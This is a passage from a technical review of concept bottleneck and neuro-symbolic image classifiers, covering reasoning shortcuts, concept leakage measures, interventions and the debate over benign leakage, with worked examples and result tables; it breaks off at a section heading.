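In these examples the model received the correct rule, as is common in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. A concept bottleneck model usually has to learn the rule, in the form of its label predictor. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case, where a model can give right answers even if its concepts, its rule or both are wrong.

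If the model learns the rule and has no concept labels, the names of its concepts are arbitrary. It can use "8" for every 4, as long as its label predictor adds 4 whenever it receives an "8". Bortolotti and colleagues accept such solutions. They say a model has the "intended semantics" if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering the concepts and renaming their values one-to-one, and if its label predictor undoes these changes before applying the correct rule. A model that fits the labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics has found a joint reasoning shortcut.

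They prove that no model can end up in one under four conditions:

1. Each input determines its true concepts.
2. The true concepts determine the label.
3. The label predictor never becomes more confident by hedging between two combinations of concepts that lead to different answers.
4. The task has no joint shortcuts in which the model commits to one reading of each input and one answer for each reading.

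When these conditions hold, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics, and the concepts and label predictor are called identified. The first condition is doubtful for CIFAR-100, because a small photograph may not show whether a child is a boy or a girl.

Adding two digits meets the fourth condition if the training data include every pair. Two pictures of the same digit sum to 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. These sums are all different, so no two digits can share a symbol, and using ten different symbols for the ten digits only renames them. If the label is only whether the sum is odd or even, two equal digits always give "even", and nothing prevents the model from giving different digits the same symbol.

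A model can meet this definition of identification and still give false explanations. The goldfinch classifier that swapped "yellow belly" and "cone-shaped beak" counts as having the intended semantics, because swapping the names back repairs it. Its explanations are false until someone does this, and finding the right names requires labelled examples. Renaming cannot separate two concepts that the model has merged.

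Learning the rule also adds shortcuts, though fewer than the raw counts suggest. For a small version of the odd-or-even sum task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 111,000 with a learned one. Most of the 111,000 differ only in how the label predictor treats symbols that the model never uses, and without these duplicates the number is about 127. In their largest version, a learned rule gives 4.2 million shortcuts without duplicates, compared with 262,000 for a fixed rule.

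### Do trained models take the shortcuts?

To test whether training finds wrong solutions in practice, Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models without concept labels on three tasks. The first two were to add two handwritten digits and to say whether their sum is odd. The third was to sort computer-generated scenes from the Clevr dataset, each with two to four objects, into three classes that depend on the objects' shapes, colours, materials and sizes.

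Before scoring the concepts, the researchers matched the learned symbols to the true values as well as possible, so renaming alone did not lower the scores. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Collapse is the share of the available concept values that the model never uses. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule, while the CBM and Deep Symbolic Learning had to learn it.

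| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Sum of two digits | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Is the sum odd? | CBM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Is the sum odd? | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Is the sum odd? | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
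| Clevr | CBM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

All three models learned to tell the digits apart when the labels were sums, without any digit labels. The same designs failed to do this on the same kind of pictures when the labels were "odd" and "even". So the designs can learn the right concepts, but the odd/even task didn't require them to.

The results for Deep Symbolic Learning suggest which shortcut it found. A collapse of 0.80 means that it used two symbols for the ten digits, presumably one for even digits and one for odd. If the matching assigns these symbols to 4 and 7, the model labels every even digit "4" and every odd digit "7". It then finds every 4, but only one in five of the digits it labels "4" is a 4, which gives an F1 of 1/3. The F1 for 7 is the same, and the other eight digits score 0. The average over the ten digits is 0.07, which matches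 the score in the table.

Fitting the labels well does not guarantee good concepts, even when the task has no shortcuts. The CBM in the table had a small extra training term that spreads its predictions over all the concepts. Without that term, the CBM still scored 0.98 on the sums but only 0.74 on the digits. The theorem applies to a perfect fit, and other solutions are evidently still possible at a score of 0.98.

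### What the remedies can and cannot rule out

One remedy is to make the concept predictor process each object separately, which limits what it can learn. Marconato and colleagues test this on a task where the label is whether two binary digits differ. A predictor that processes both digits together has 15 shortcuts, while one that processes them separately has only one, which swaps 0 and 1. Bortolotti and colleagues used separate processing in all their experiments, so the failures in the table occurred despite this.

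Other remedies add a term to the training loss:

- *Reconstruction* requires the model to redraw the input from its concepts. This is hard if a 3 and a 5 share a symbol, but easy if they have merely exchanged symbols.
- *Contrastive learning* rewards the model for giving altered copies of one picture the same concepts and different pictures different ones. It also works against merging but not against exchanges.
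- *Entropy maximisation* rewards the model for using all concept values about equally often, whatever they stand for.

None of these terms refers to the meaning of a symbol, so at best they should prevent merging. When Bortolotti and colleagues tried them on the odd-or-even sums, contrastive learning reduced collapse, but none of the three improved the concept scores or the learned rule, even in combination. Adding concept labels, two digits at a time, improved all the measures. Training the label predictor directly on true digits and their correct answers did not help much by itself, as expected, because even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, misread most of the digits in this task.

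Even with labels for every concept, a CBM can learn to combine the concepts by a rule that fails on new combinations. In another experiment, the training pairs included every parity pattern except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit such data by reducing each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second from the first. On the missing pattern this gives −1, which is neither of the two possible answers. Without concept labels, the CBM had a label F1 of 0.99 on the familiar patterns and 0.01 on the missing one. Concept labels for all the digits raised the F1 on the missing pattern only to 0.40. Adding direct training of the label predictor raised it to 0.97.

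### One labelled picture per concept

Labelling every concept in every picture is expensive, so recent work has tried to make do with a handful of labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use labelled pictures as anchors. The network turns each picture into a vector, and the average vector of the labelled pictures for a concept becomes that concept's prototype. For a new picture with vector z, the probability of concept c is proportional to

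exp(−‖z − p_c‖²),

where p_c is the prototype, so closer prototypes get higher probabilities. The network trains on the task labels and the labelled pictures together, and the rule is fixed. A reading that satisfies the rule but places a 3 near the prototype for 4 now conflicts with what a labelled 4 looks like.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this on three tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the label is the sum of two digits, and the digits in each training pair are both even or both odd. Kand-Logic has pictures of coloured shapes that may or may not form a logical pattern. BDD-OIA has dashcam images, with driving actions as labels and 21 possible reasons for them, such as a red light, as concepts. The first two tasks had one labelled picture per concept, and BDD-OIA had 126 labelled images. As a control, they first trained an ordinary concept predictor on the labelled pictures, adding more than 150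 altered copies in the first two tasks. The table gives concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog.

| Task | No concept labels | Trained first on labelled pictures | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the coloured shapes, nearly all of the improvement came from the labelled pictures, and the prototypes added little. The prototypes helped much more on the digits. On real driving scenes they doubled the score to 0.16, which is still far too low to trust the model's explanations.

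*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines anchors with a search through the possible readings. If two digits have the sum 10, there are nine candidate pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The method compares the two pictures with one labelled example of each digit, gives more weight to the pairs that match best, and trains the network towards the weighted result. It was tested on MNIST-EvenOdd, where each test pair combines an even and an odd digit. This never happens in training, so a shortcut that fits only the training sums would give wrong answers. An earlier method that searches the candidates without anchors read 27% of the digits correctly, and the new one read 96%. Accuracy on the sums rose from 5% to 93%.

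They also tested small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, labeled only as valid or invalid. Swapping digits consistently throughout a board never changes its validity, so all 4! = 24 ways of naming the four digits fit the labels. Without anchors, the earlier method judged 76% of the boards correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly. With anchors, these figures rose to 90% and 99%.

Anchoring isn't fully reliable yet. When Galván-López and colleagues reran a version of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method on MNIST-EvenOdd, its digit accuracy averaged 85%, compared with 98% in the original paper. Accuracy varied widely because some runs still ended in shortcuts. The newer method also depends on more than anchors. On Sudoku, removing the anchors reduced its digit accuracy from 99% to 90%, while allowing only one candidate reading at a time reduced it to 73%.

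### How far richer tasks and a few labels go

Reasoning shortcuts may be a product of artificially poor tasks, and richer tasks and a few concept labels might remove most of them. The results on handwritten digits largely support this. Labels for sums rather than parity were enough to recover the digits, and so was one labelled picture of each digit.

But richer labels help only if they rule out wrong readings. Suppose we train the model with six possible readings on a second label, whether the second digit is larger than the first. The second digit is larger in both training pairs, and it stays larger if the model reads 2 as 0 or 1, so those readings still fit. If the second label is instead the product of the two digits, only the correct reading fits, because 2 is the only value of a for which a(5 − a) = 6 and a(6 − a) = 8. Marconato and colleagues reach the same conclusion about these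 two labels with a similar example.

Another option is to add pairs to the training data. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) sets up this kind of experiment on a small sum task, adding 0 + 2 = 2 and then similar sums for 3 and 4. If the model already reads 0 correctly, the first added sum is enough to fix all three digits in the example above. The model must then read 2 as 2, and the two original sums determine 3 and 4. The counterpart for CIFAR-100 would be to train on two different groupings of the classes at once. Two classes would then remain interchangeable only if they shared a super-class in both groupings.

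This works when the developer knows which concepts the model might confuse and can obtain labels that separate them. In the driving example, no number of "stop" labels can separate pedestrians from red lights, because both always require stopping. A new rule might separate them, but the developer can only use rules that are consistent with actual traffic law.

A small set of concept labels also has to cover the right concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training data and no other digits, and DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.01. It reached 0.96 only when they added entropy maximisation. On Kand-Logic, leaving one concept without a labelled picture reduced their own method's score from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving out two reduced it to 0.42.

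Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled picture per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every picture. The proof assumes that the network's vectors for each concept form a separate cluster. Digits and coloured shapes come close to this, but the reasons for a driving decision appear in cluttered scenes, often several at a time, which may be why the method did much worse on them. Both anchoring papers also supply the correct rule, so their results may not carry over to a CBM that learns its label predictor, especially since full concept labels did so little for the missing pairs in Bortolotti and colleagues' experiment.

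The reply therefore holds for tasks with clearly separable concepts, a known rule and at least one example of everything. For other tasks, Marconato and colleagues describe a way to find which concepts the class labels leave undetermined, without using concept labels. The developer trains several models to predict the classes well while encouraging them to use different concepts. In the driving task, one model may report pedestrians as red lights and another red lights as pedestrians, while all of them agree on green lights. Disagreement shows that the task doesn't determine a concept, but agreement doesn't prove the concept right, since all the models may have found the same shortcut. The developer can then focus concept labelling on pedestrians and red lights, which Marconato and colleagues report removes shortcuts with fewer labels.

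## Class information hidden in concept scores, and whether it does harm

Concept labels for every training photograph rule out most reasoning shortcuts, because the output of a model that scores yellow bellies as red wings won't match the labels. But the labels don't prevent leakage, the extra class information found in the scores of the one-concept knee models.

Suppose a CBM has to tell species A from species B, and both have red wings. It gives "red wing" a score of 0.81 in photographs of A and 0.93 in photographs of B. Both scores round to 1, so concept accuracy is perfect. If the label predictor gives species B a logit of 50 × score − 43.5 and species A a logit of 0, B's logit is −3 for photographs of A and +3 for photographs of B, and the softmax gives the correct species a probability of 95% in both cases. The user sees the same explanation, "red wing", for both birds, although the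 two species share that feature.

Joint training favours this solution. With the usual logarithmic losses, lowering the score from 0.93 to 0.81 in half the photographs raises the average concept loss by 0.07, but it lets the label predictor tell the species apart, which cuts the task loss from 0.69 to 0.05. The total loss therefore falls as long as λ, the weight of the concept loss, is below about 9. A larger λ doesn't prevent this, because a label predictor with larger weights can separate the species with a smaller gap between the scores.

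### Leakage without class labels

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) blamed joint training for the leakage and suggested training the concept predictor without class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that this is not enough to prevent leakage.

In one experiment, researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were absent from every image. A second network then predicted from the two concept scores whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept labels would give 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, but the network reached 69%.

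Mahinpei and colleagues attribute this to how a classifier produces its scores. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. Two pictures that are clearly not 4s can still lie at different distances from that boundary, and the distance carries some information about their shape. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the pictures vary most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept predictor was trained without odd or even labels, so this leakage was a by-product of using continuous scores.

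A concept score can leak class information even if it is a sensible estimate. If species A usually perches in the shade, a good concept predictor will be less confident about the bird's wing colour, and the lower scores will reveal the species.

A missing concept makes the problem worse. In a second experiment, the class was positive if at least two of three yes-or-no concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow an ROC-AUC of at most 0.875 for the class, yet a jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the third concept with an ROC-AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent. The researchers then added an unlabeled unit to capture the missing concept, but it did so in only some training runs.

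The obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, so that 0.81 and 0.93 both become 1. A model that does this is called a hard CBM, and the ordinary version is called a soft one. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, credit the design to Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), who also proposed a version that predicts the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. A binary score can carry extra information only where it is wrong, so high concept accuracy limits leakage in a hard CBM in a way that it can't in a soft one. Mahinpei and colleagues had already warned that rounding does not fully prevent leakage, because even random binary concepts capture a good deal about the data if there are enough of them.

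How much rounding reduces accuracy depends on the concepts. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained soft and hard CBMs and found almost no difference on birds, with 67.5% accuracy for the soft CBM and 67.3% for the hard one. On CIFAR-100, they scored 39.3% and 38.0%. But when Almudévar and colleagues chose concepts that were weak predictors of the class, a soft CBM still classified 99.9% of the pictures correctly, while a model with binary concepts classified only 24.2% correctly. Nearly all of the soft model's success must have come from information that the concepts don't contain.

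### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage and gives a measure for each. Both measures use mutual information, I(a, b), the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. The total uncertainty about b is its entropy, H(b). Here, c is a true concept, ĉ is the model's score for it, and y is the class.

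Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the information about the class that a score contains beyond what the true concept contains:

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i, y)/H(y) − I(c_i, y)/H(y)).

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the corresponding excess between two concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts. The true values must be subtracted because a concept is supposed to provide information about the class, and many concepts really do occur together.

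In the following invented example, red wings are common in species A and rare in species B.

| Species | Red wing | Photographs | Score for "red wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40 | 0.81 |
| A | No | 10 | 0.07 |
| B | Yes | 10 | 0.93 |
| B | No | 40 | 0.19 |

Identifying one of two equally common species takes one bit of information. The true concept provides 0.28 bits, since 40 out of 50 examples with a red wing are species A. The score provides the whole bit, because each of its four values occurs in only one species. The CTL is therefore 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, although concept accuracy is 100%.

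Suppose a second concept, "curved beak", has the same frequencies and is unrelated to wing colour within each species. If its score reveals the species in the same way, the two scores also predict each other, because both contain the species, even if no information about beaks entered the wing score directly. The normalised information between the scores is 0.58, compared with 0.10 between the true concepts, so the ICL is about 0.48.

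Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, found this pattern in a CBM for news articles with pictures, where concepts with more CTL also tended to have more ICL. They then added a version of CTL to the training loss, expecting it to reduce both.

Interconcept leakage matters most when people define two concepts separately. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade, which is how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which is how far the cancer has spread. Grade and stage are correlated, but a doctor who reads a score for grade doesn't expect it to include information about stage.

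Mutual information measures how much information a score contains, but not whether the label predictor uses it. In the table, the values for A and B alternate along the scale, so a linear label predictor could not determine the species from this score alone. A high CTL shows that a score is not faithful to its name, but a different kind of test is needed to show that the prediction depended on the extra information.

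### When a correct edit makes the answer worse

Interventions provide such a test, although their usual purpose is to improve the model's answers. Park simulated a user who supplies the true values of the concepts the model is least sure of. On birds, five such corrections raised a hard CBM's accuracy from 67.3% to 76.8%. They raised the accuracy of Park's own model from 72.4% to 96.9%, because it also updates the other concepts. It learns typical combinations of concepts, such as those of uniformly black birds, and each correction makes some combinations more likely and others less likely. These gains depend on the user being right. When Park made a fifth of the answers wrong, the hard CBM's average accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections fell from 96% to 83%.

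*Measuring What Matters* points out that a user can also intervene on the input, for example by enhancing faint dots in a photograph of skin until the model detects them. The benefit of either kind of intervention is the accuracy after it minus the accuracy before it, which can be negative even if the user makes no mistakes.

The first example shows why. The model scores "red wing" at 0.81 for a bird of species A and correctly answers A. A birdwatcher confirms that the wing is red and sets the score to 1. Species B now gets 50 × 1 − 43.5 = 6.5 points, and the model answers B with a probability of 99.8%. The edit was correct, but it removed the difference between 0.81 and 0.93 that the label predictor used to tell the species apart. In some of their models, Koh and colleagues avoided extreme values by setting a score to the 95th percentile of its usual range for "present" and to the 5th percentile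 for "absent". That wouldn't help here, because species B's scores are at the upper end of the usual range.

Parisini and colleagues found an equally stark effect in two soft CBMs for computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The models differed only in λ, and both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy. When the researchers replaced all the scores with the true concept values, the model with λ = 0.1 stayed at 100% task accuracy, while the model with λ = 0.01 dropped to about 33%. There were no concept errors to correct, so the replacement only moved scores that were already on the right side of 0.5 to exactly 0 or 1.

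To test whether their measures predict this behaviour, Parisini and colleagues trained many soft models on six versions of three synthetic datasets. They gave each model's label predictor the true concepts and measured how far its accuracy fell short of that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts from the start. The correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. For an older measure, which involves training small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.82. CTL did better than the older measure on all six versions, but ICL did so on only three. The evidence is therefore good for CTL, which measures class information, and mixed for ICL, which measures information about other concepts, though all of it comes from synthetic data.

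They also used the measures to look for causes. Leakage fell as λ rose, though never to zero. It increased in eight of nine comparisons when about a third of the concepts were removed, and in seven of nine when a linear label predictor was given a task that is not linear in the concepts. In both situations, the label predictor could not have produced the right answers from true concept values, and the missing information reached it through the concept scores.

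A model that responds well to interventions may still leak. In a CEM, an intervention switches between two vectors that both depend on the photograph, which leaves much of the extra information in place. In 2025 Parisini and colleagues concluded that CEMs are not interpretable, regardless of their settings. The journal version, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2026), more mildly describes the concepts-task leakage in CEMs as "present by design".

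### What the training objective leaves out

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage is to be expected from the way CBMs are trained. The concept loss rewards a model if it can predict "red wing" from the unit of that name, but doesn't penalise the unit for containing other information. A unit could encode the entire photograph and the concept loss would still be perfect, as long as "red wing" could be recovered from it. Forcing everything through the concept units therefore creates a bottleneck only if something limits what the units can hold.

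Their remedy, the minimal CBM, has to predict each unit's value from its concept as well as the concept from the unit. For a yes-or-no concept, this means penalising the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls the red-wing unit towards the same value for all red-winged birds, whatever their species. The model also adds random noise to each unit, which obscures small differences.

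To test this, the researchers withheld some properties from the concept set and measured how much the units revealed about those properties beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table gives this extra information as a share of the total uncertainty about the withheld properties. MPI3D contains pictures of a robot arm holding an object, and the class is the object's shape.

| Dataset | Measure (%) | CBM | Minimal CBM, weak penalty | Medium | Strong |
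|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Extra information | 28.1 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| MPI3D | Task accuracy | 99.9 | 92.7 | 46.0 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Extra information | 18.5 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | Extra information | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Birds | Task accuracy | 77.6 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the remedy works as predicted. The strong penalty removes all the extra information, and accuracy falls to almost the same level as with binary concepts. The remedy is much less effective on ordinary photographs. Leakage barely falls on CIFAR-10, and the drop on bird images is within the margin of error. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult for varied images.

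The units of an ordinary CBM also held information irrelevant to the classification task. On MPI3D, they reduced uncertainty about the object's vertical position by 7.4%, compared with zero for all three minimal CBMs. This supports the claim that leakage can occur without any incentive, as long as training doesn't penalize it.

Minimal CBMs also responded better to interventions. On CIFAR-10 and birds, correcting many concepts could increase the error of an ordinary CBM. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty improved more than any other model as long as some concepts remained uncorrected. On a set of animal photographs where all the models leaked little, the models responded to interventions almost identically.

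### Training on shuffled labels

A blunter test removes the concepts' meaning entirely. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so a photograph of a lorry might get the labels of a rose. The shuffle preserved how often each concept occurred and which concepts occurred together, but the labels no longer contained any information about the picture or its class. A model that classifies by what its concepts mean should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

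Among the models with binary concepts, the hard CBM and Park's own model both scored 1.0%, and the stochastic CBM scored 5.0%. The label-free CBM, which gets its concept names from a language model and learns its scores from CLIP, reached 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when it had the correct labels. Presumably its 892 meaningless scores still preserved much of the information the frozen network had extracted from each photograph, and the label predictor could use it.

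This result supports only limited conclusions. The label-free method normally discards concepts it can't predict well, and Park had to switch this filter off because it would have removed every shuffled concept. Park also didn't run the test on an ordinary soft CBM. And a model that doesn't need meaningful concepts may still use them when it has them.

Park therefore also tested the models with correct concept labels. On CIFAR-10, revealing the true values of 50 of the 143 concepts raised the hard CBM's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free CBM's from 86.7% to 77.8%. The label-free model's scores are continuous, so revealing a concept means replacing its score with a standard value. The decline suggests that the model's label predictor relied on differences in scores that the standard value erases.

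### The case for some leakage

All these remedies reduce accuracy when the concepts don't determine the class. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss isn't a defect, because it shows that the model has stopped using other information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), written by the researcher who led the work on CEMs, takes the opposite view. It accepts that leakage can do harm but rejects the goal of eliminating it.

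A concept set is complete if the photograph adds almost no information about the class once the concepts are known, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. A set that leaves out scales, for example, isn't enough to recognise reptiles. Real sets are rarely complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Using language models to propose concepts hasn't solved this, since classifiers built on those concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If a classifier has to be accurate to be useful, and its concepts are incomplete, then other information about the class has to reach the label predictor.

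What matters on this view is where that information is. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if we can divide each concept's representation into a part C̄ that stands for the concept and a residual part R, and two conditions hold:

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual parts contain everything the photograph reveals about the class beyond the concepts.
- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), where −i means all concepts except the i-th. What "red wing" adds to our knowledge of the class is in the part that an intervention changes.

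In the example with 0.81 and 0.93, a single number encodes both the species and the wing colour, so a user who edits the wing colour also erases the species information. If a separate unit held the species information, setting "red wing" to 1 would leave it intact.

To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term, L_int, to the training loss. L_int is the task loss after all concept scores are replaced with their true values, so the label predictor has to use the corrected concepts and whatever the residual parts provide. Under some idealised assumptions, minimising L_int is the same as maximising sufficiency. Minimising L_int doesn't guarantee localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that neural networks will tend towards it because using the corrected score directly is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

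A small experiment supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, picked 22 of its units, and replaced their values with true concept values in the L_int term during training. The network learned to respond to interventions on these units. The units also began to track the concepts, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.81, although no term in the loss directly trained them to do so.

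The main experiment uses bird data with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. It compares an independent CBM, which has little leakage, with a hybrid CBM that is trained with L_int and has 500 additional units without concept labels.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average ROC-AUC of the concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The hybrid also responded better to interventions. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. This improvement came from L_int, since large hybrids without it hardly responded to interventions. CEMs trained without random replacements hardly responded either.

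Espinosa Zarlenga also tested whether the hybrid uses the concepts the same way as the independent model, by comparing the five units with the largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent CBMs from different training runs shared 4.5, while a hybrid without L_int shared only 2.0 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why we would call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid.

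The five largest weights are only part of the computation. The hybrid also has 500 unnamed units, and many small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Bypassing the named concepts adds almost 26 points of accuracy here, and those concepts can't account for the gain, which was also true of the hybrid post-hoc CBM on CIFAR-100. Concept ROC-AUC isn't a reliable measure of leakage, since Parisini and colleagues found models with the same ROC-AUC but very different amounts of leakage.

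Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept set every explanation is partial, even that of a model without leakage, so the choice is between two partial explanations, one of which comes with much better answers. But a hard CBM's concepts fully account for the answer it gives, even when that answer is wrong. They are partial only because they can't account for the bird's true species. The leaky hybrid classifies better, but its concepts don't fully account for its own answer, so only the hard CBM's explanation is faithful to the model's computation.

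Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the defence leaves one worry largely unanswered. Leaked information may include accidental regularities, such as a species' usual background, and may make interventions less reliable on photographs unlike those in training. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this a legitimate concern but a general weakness of neural networks, not one specific to concepts. The cause is general, but the consequence is more serious in a concept-based model because its users have reason to think that the background doesn't affect its predictions.

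### Correcting a few concepts at a time

L_int trains the model for the case in which a user corrects every concept, but hardly anyone will check hundreds of concepts for one photograph. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied what happens when a user corrects only some of them. The group includes Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a senior author on the CTL and ICL work.

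They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average task loss after the correction minus the average before it. They then prove that correcting concepts can do harm even when leakage is benign. For any small ε and any large M, there is a task in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency fails by less than ε, and correcting the concepts raises the expected squared error by more than M.

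Suppose, for example, that a concept predictor regularly misses red wings in backlit photographs, and that one of the unnamed units registers the backlighting. The label predictor can learn that "no red wing" together with backlighting means a cardinal. If a birdwatcher then corrects the score to "red wing", the unnamed unit still registers backlighting, and the label predictor receives a combination that did not occur in training. It still compensates for the mistake that the birdwatcher has corrected.

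The theorem covers approximate sufficiency, which is how Espinosa Zarlenga stated the condition, not exact sufficiency. Its finding that harm can be unlimited also depends on squared error, which has no upper bound for a numerical prediction, whereas a bird classifier can do no worse than name the wrong species. Experiments are needed to show how often corrections do harm in practice, and how much.

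Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts for the bird photographs and trained hybrid CBMs on each. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and measured the loss after each correction. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int, so on this measure the defence was right. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting level at some point.

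They therefore added a second term, L_mono, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the largest rise fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy stayed at about 78%. The mean squared error of the concept scores was slightly higher with the extra terms, at 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both, compared with 0.141 without them.

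These rises are small and averaged over many photographs, so 91.2% doesn't mean that nine in ten corrections spoil an answer. Still, half of the orders included a harmful stage even with a loss designed to prevent it. Harm also tended to be greater when the concept set left out more of what determines the species, which is the situation in which Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary.

The results also complicate the case against leakage, because some of the harm attributed to it may come from giving a label predictor inputs unlike those it was trained on. Parisini and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy after interventions as certain proof that a model leaks. But Verghese and colleagues point out that a partial correction can produce an unfamiliar combination even with a complete concept set, for example if a user corrects the colour of the crown but not that of the throat, which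 usually matches it. On CIFAR-10, Park also saw the accuracy of hard CBMs fall when the simulated user had revealed nearly all the concepts, although those models pass on only binary values.

### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides now accept that uncontrolled leakage can ruin interventions, and that a strict bottleneck loses accuracy if important concepts are missing. They disagree about what an explanation must do. Parisini and colleagues and Almudévar and colleagues think a concept score should contain only its concept, since otherwise a user can't tell what the model's answer depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga asks only that the named concepts are accurate and that correcting them has the effect an expert would expect. Espinosa Zarlenga also regards the claim that leakage makes a model uninterpretable as unfalsifiable until someone specifies how to measure interpretability.

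The disagreement extends to the evidence. CTL and ICL measure what the scores contain, so a hybrid whose 22 named scores had no leaked information would do well on both, even if its 500 other units determined most answers. Interventions measure how the model responds when someone edits its concept scores, so a model can do well on them even if most of its reasoning is hidden. Neither kind of test measures how much a hybrid's named concepts contributed to a particular answer.

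They also disagree about what to do when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues argue that if soft scores predict the class much better than the true concept labels do, the concept set is probably incomplete and experts should revise it. Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that experts can ever complete the set for realistic tasks, and would let the model supply the missing information without naming it.

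## Where the accuracy of bird classifiers comes from

Most of the results on birds so far come from one dataset, CUB-200-2011, which Wah, Branson and colleagues built and describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Some of its 200 species are hard to tell apart even for expert birdwatchers. Online workers marked the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph and described the bird under 28 headings, such as belly colour. The possible answers add up to 312 yes-or-no attributes. Five workers located each part, but only one described the attributes. Wah and colleagues warned that such labels would contain more errors than the species names.

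Researchers usually compare concept-based classifiers on CUB by task accuracy and concept accuracy. A model can score highly on both even if it recognises the species first and then infers the attributes from the species.

### One list of attributes per species

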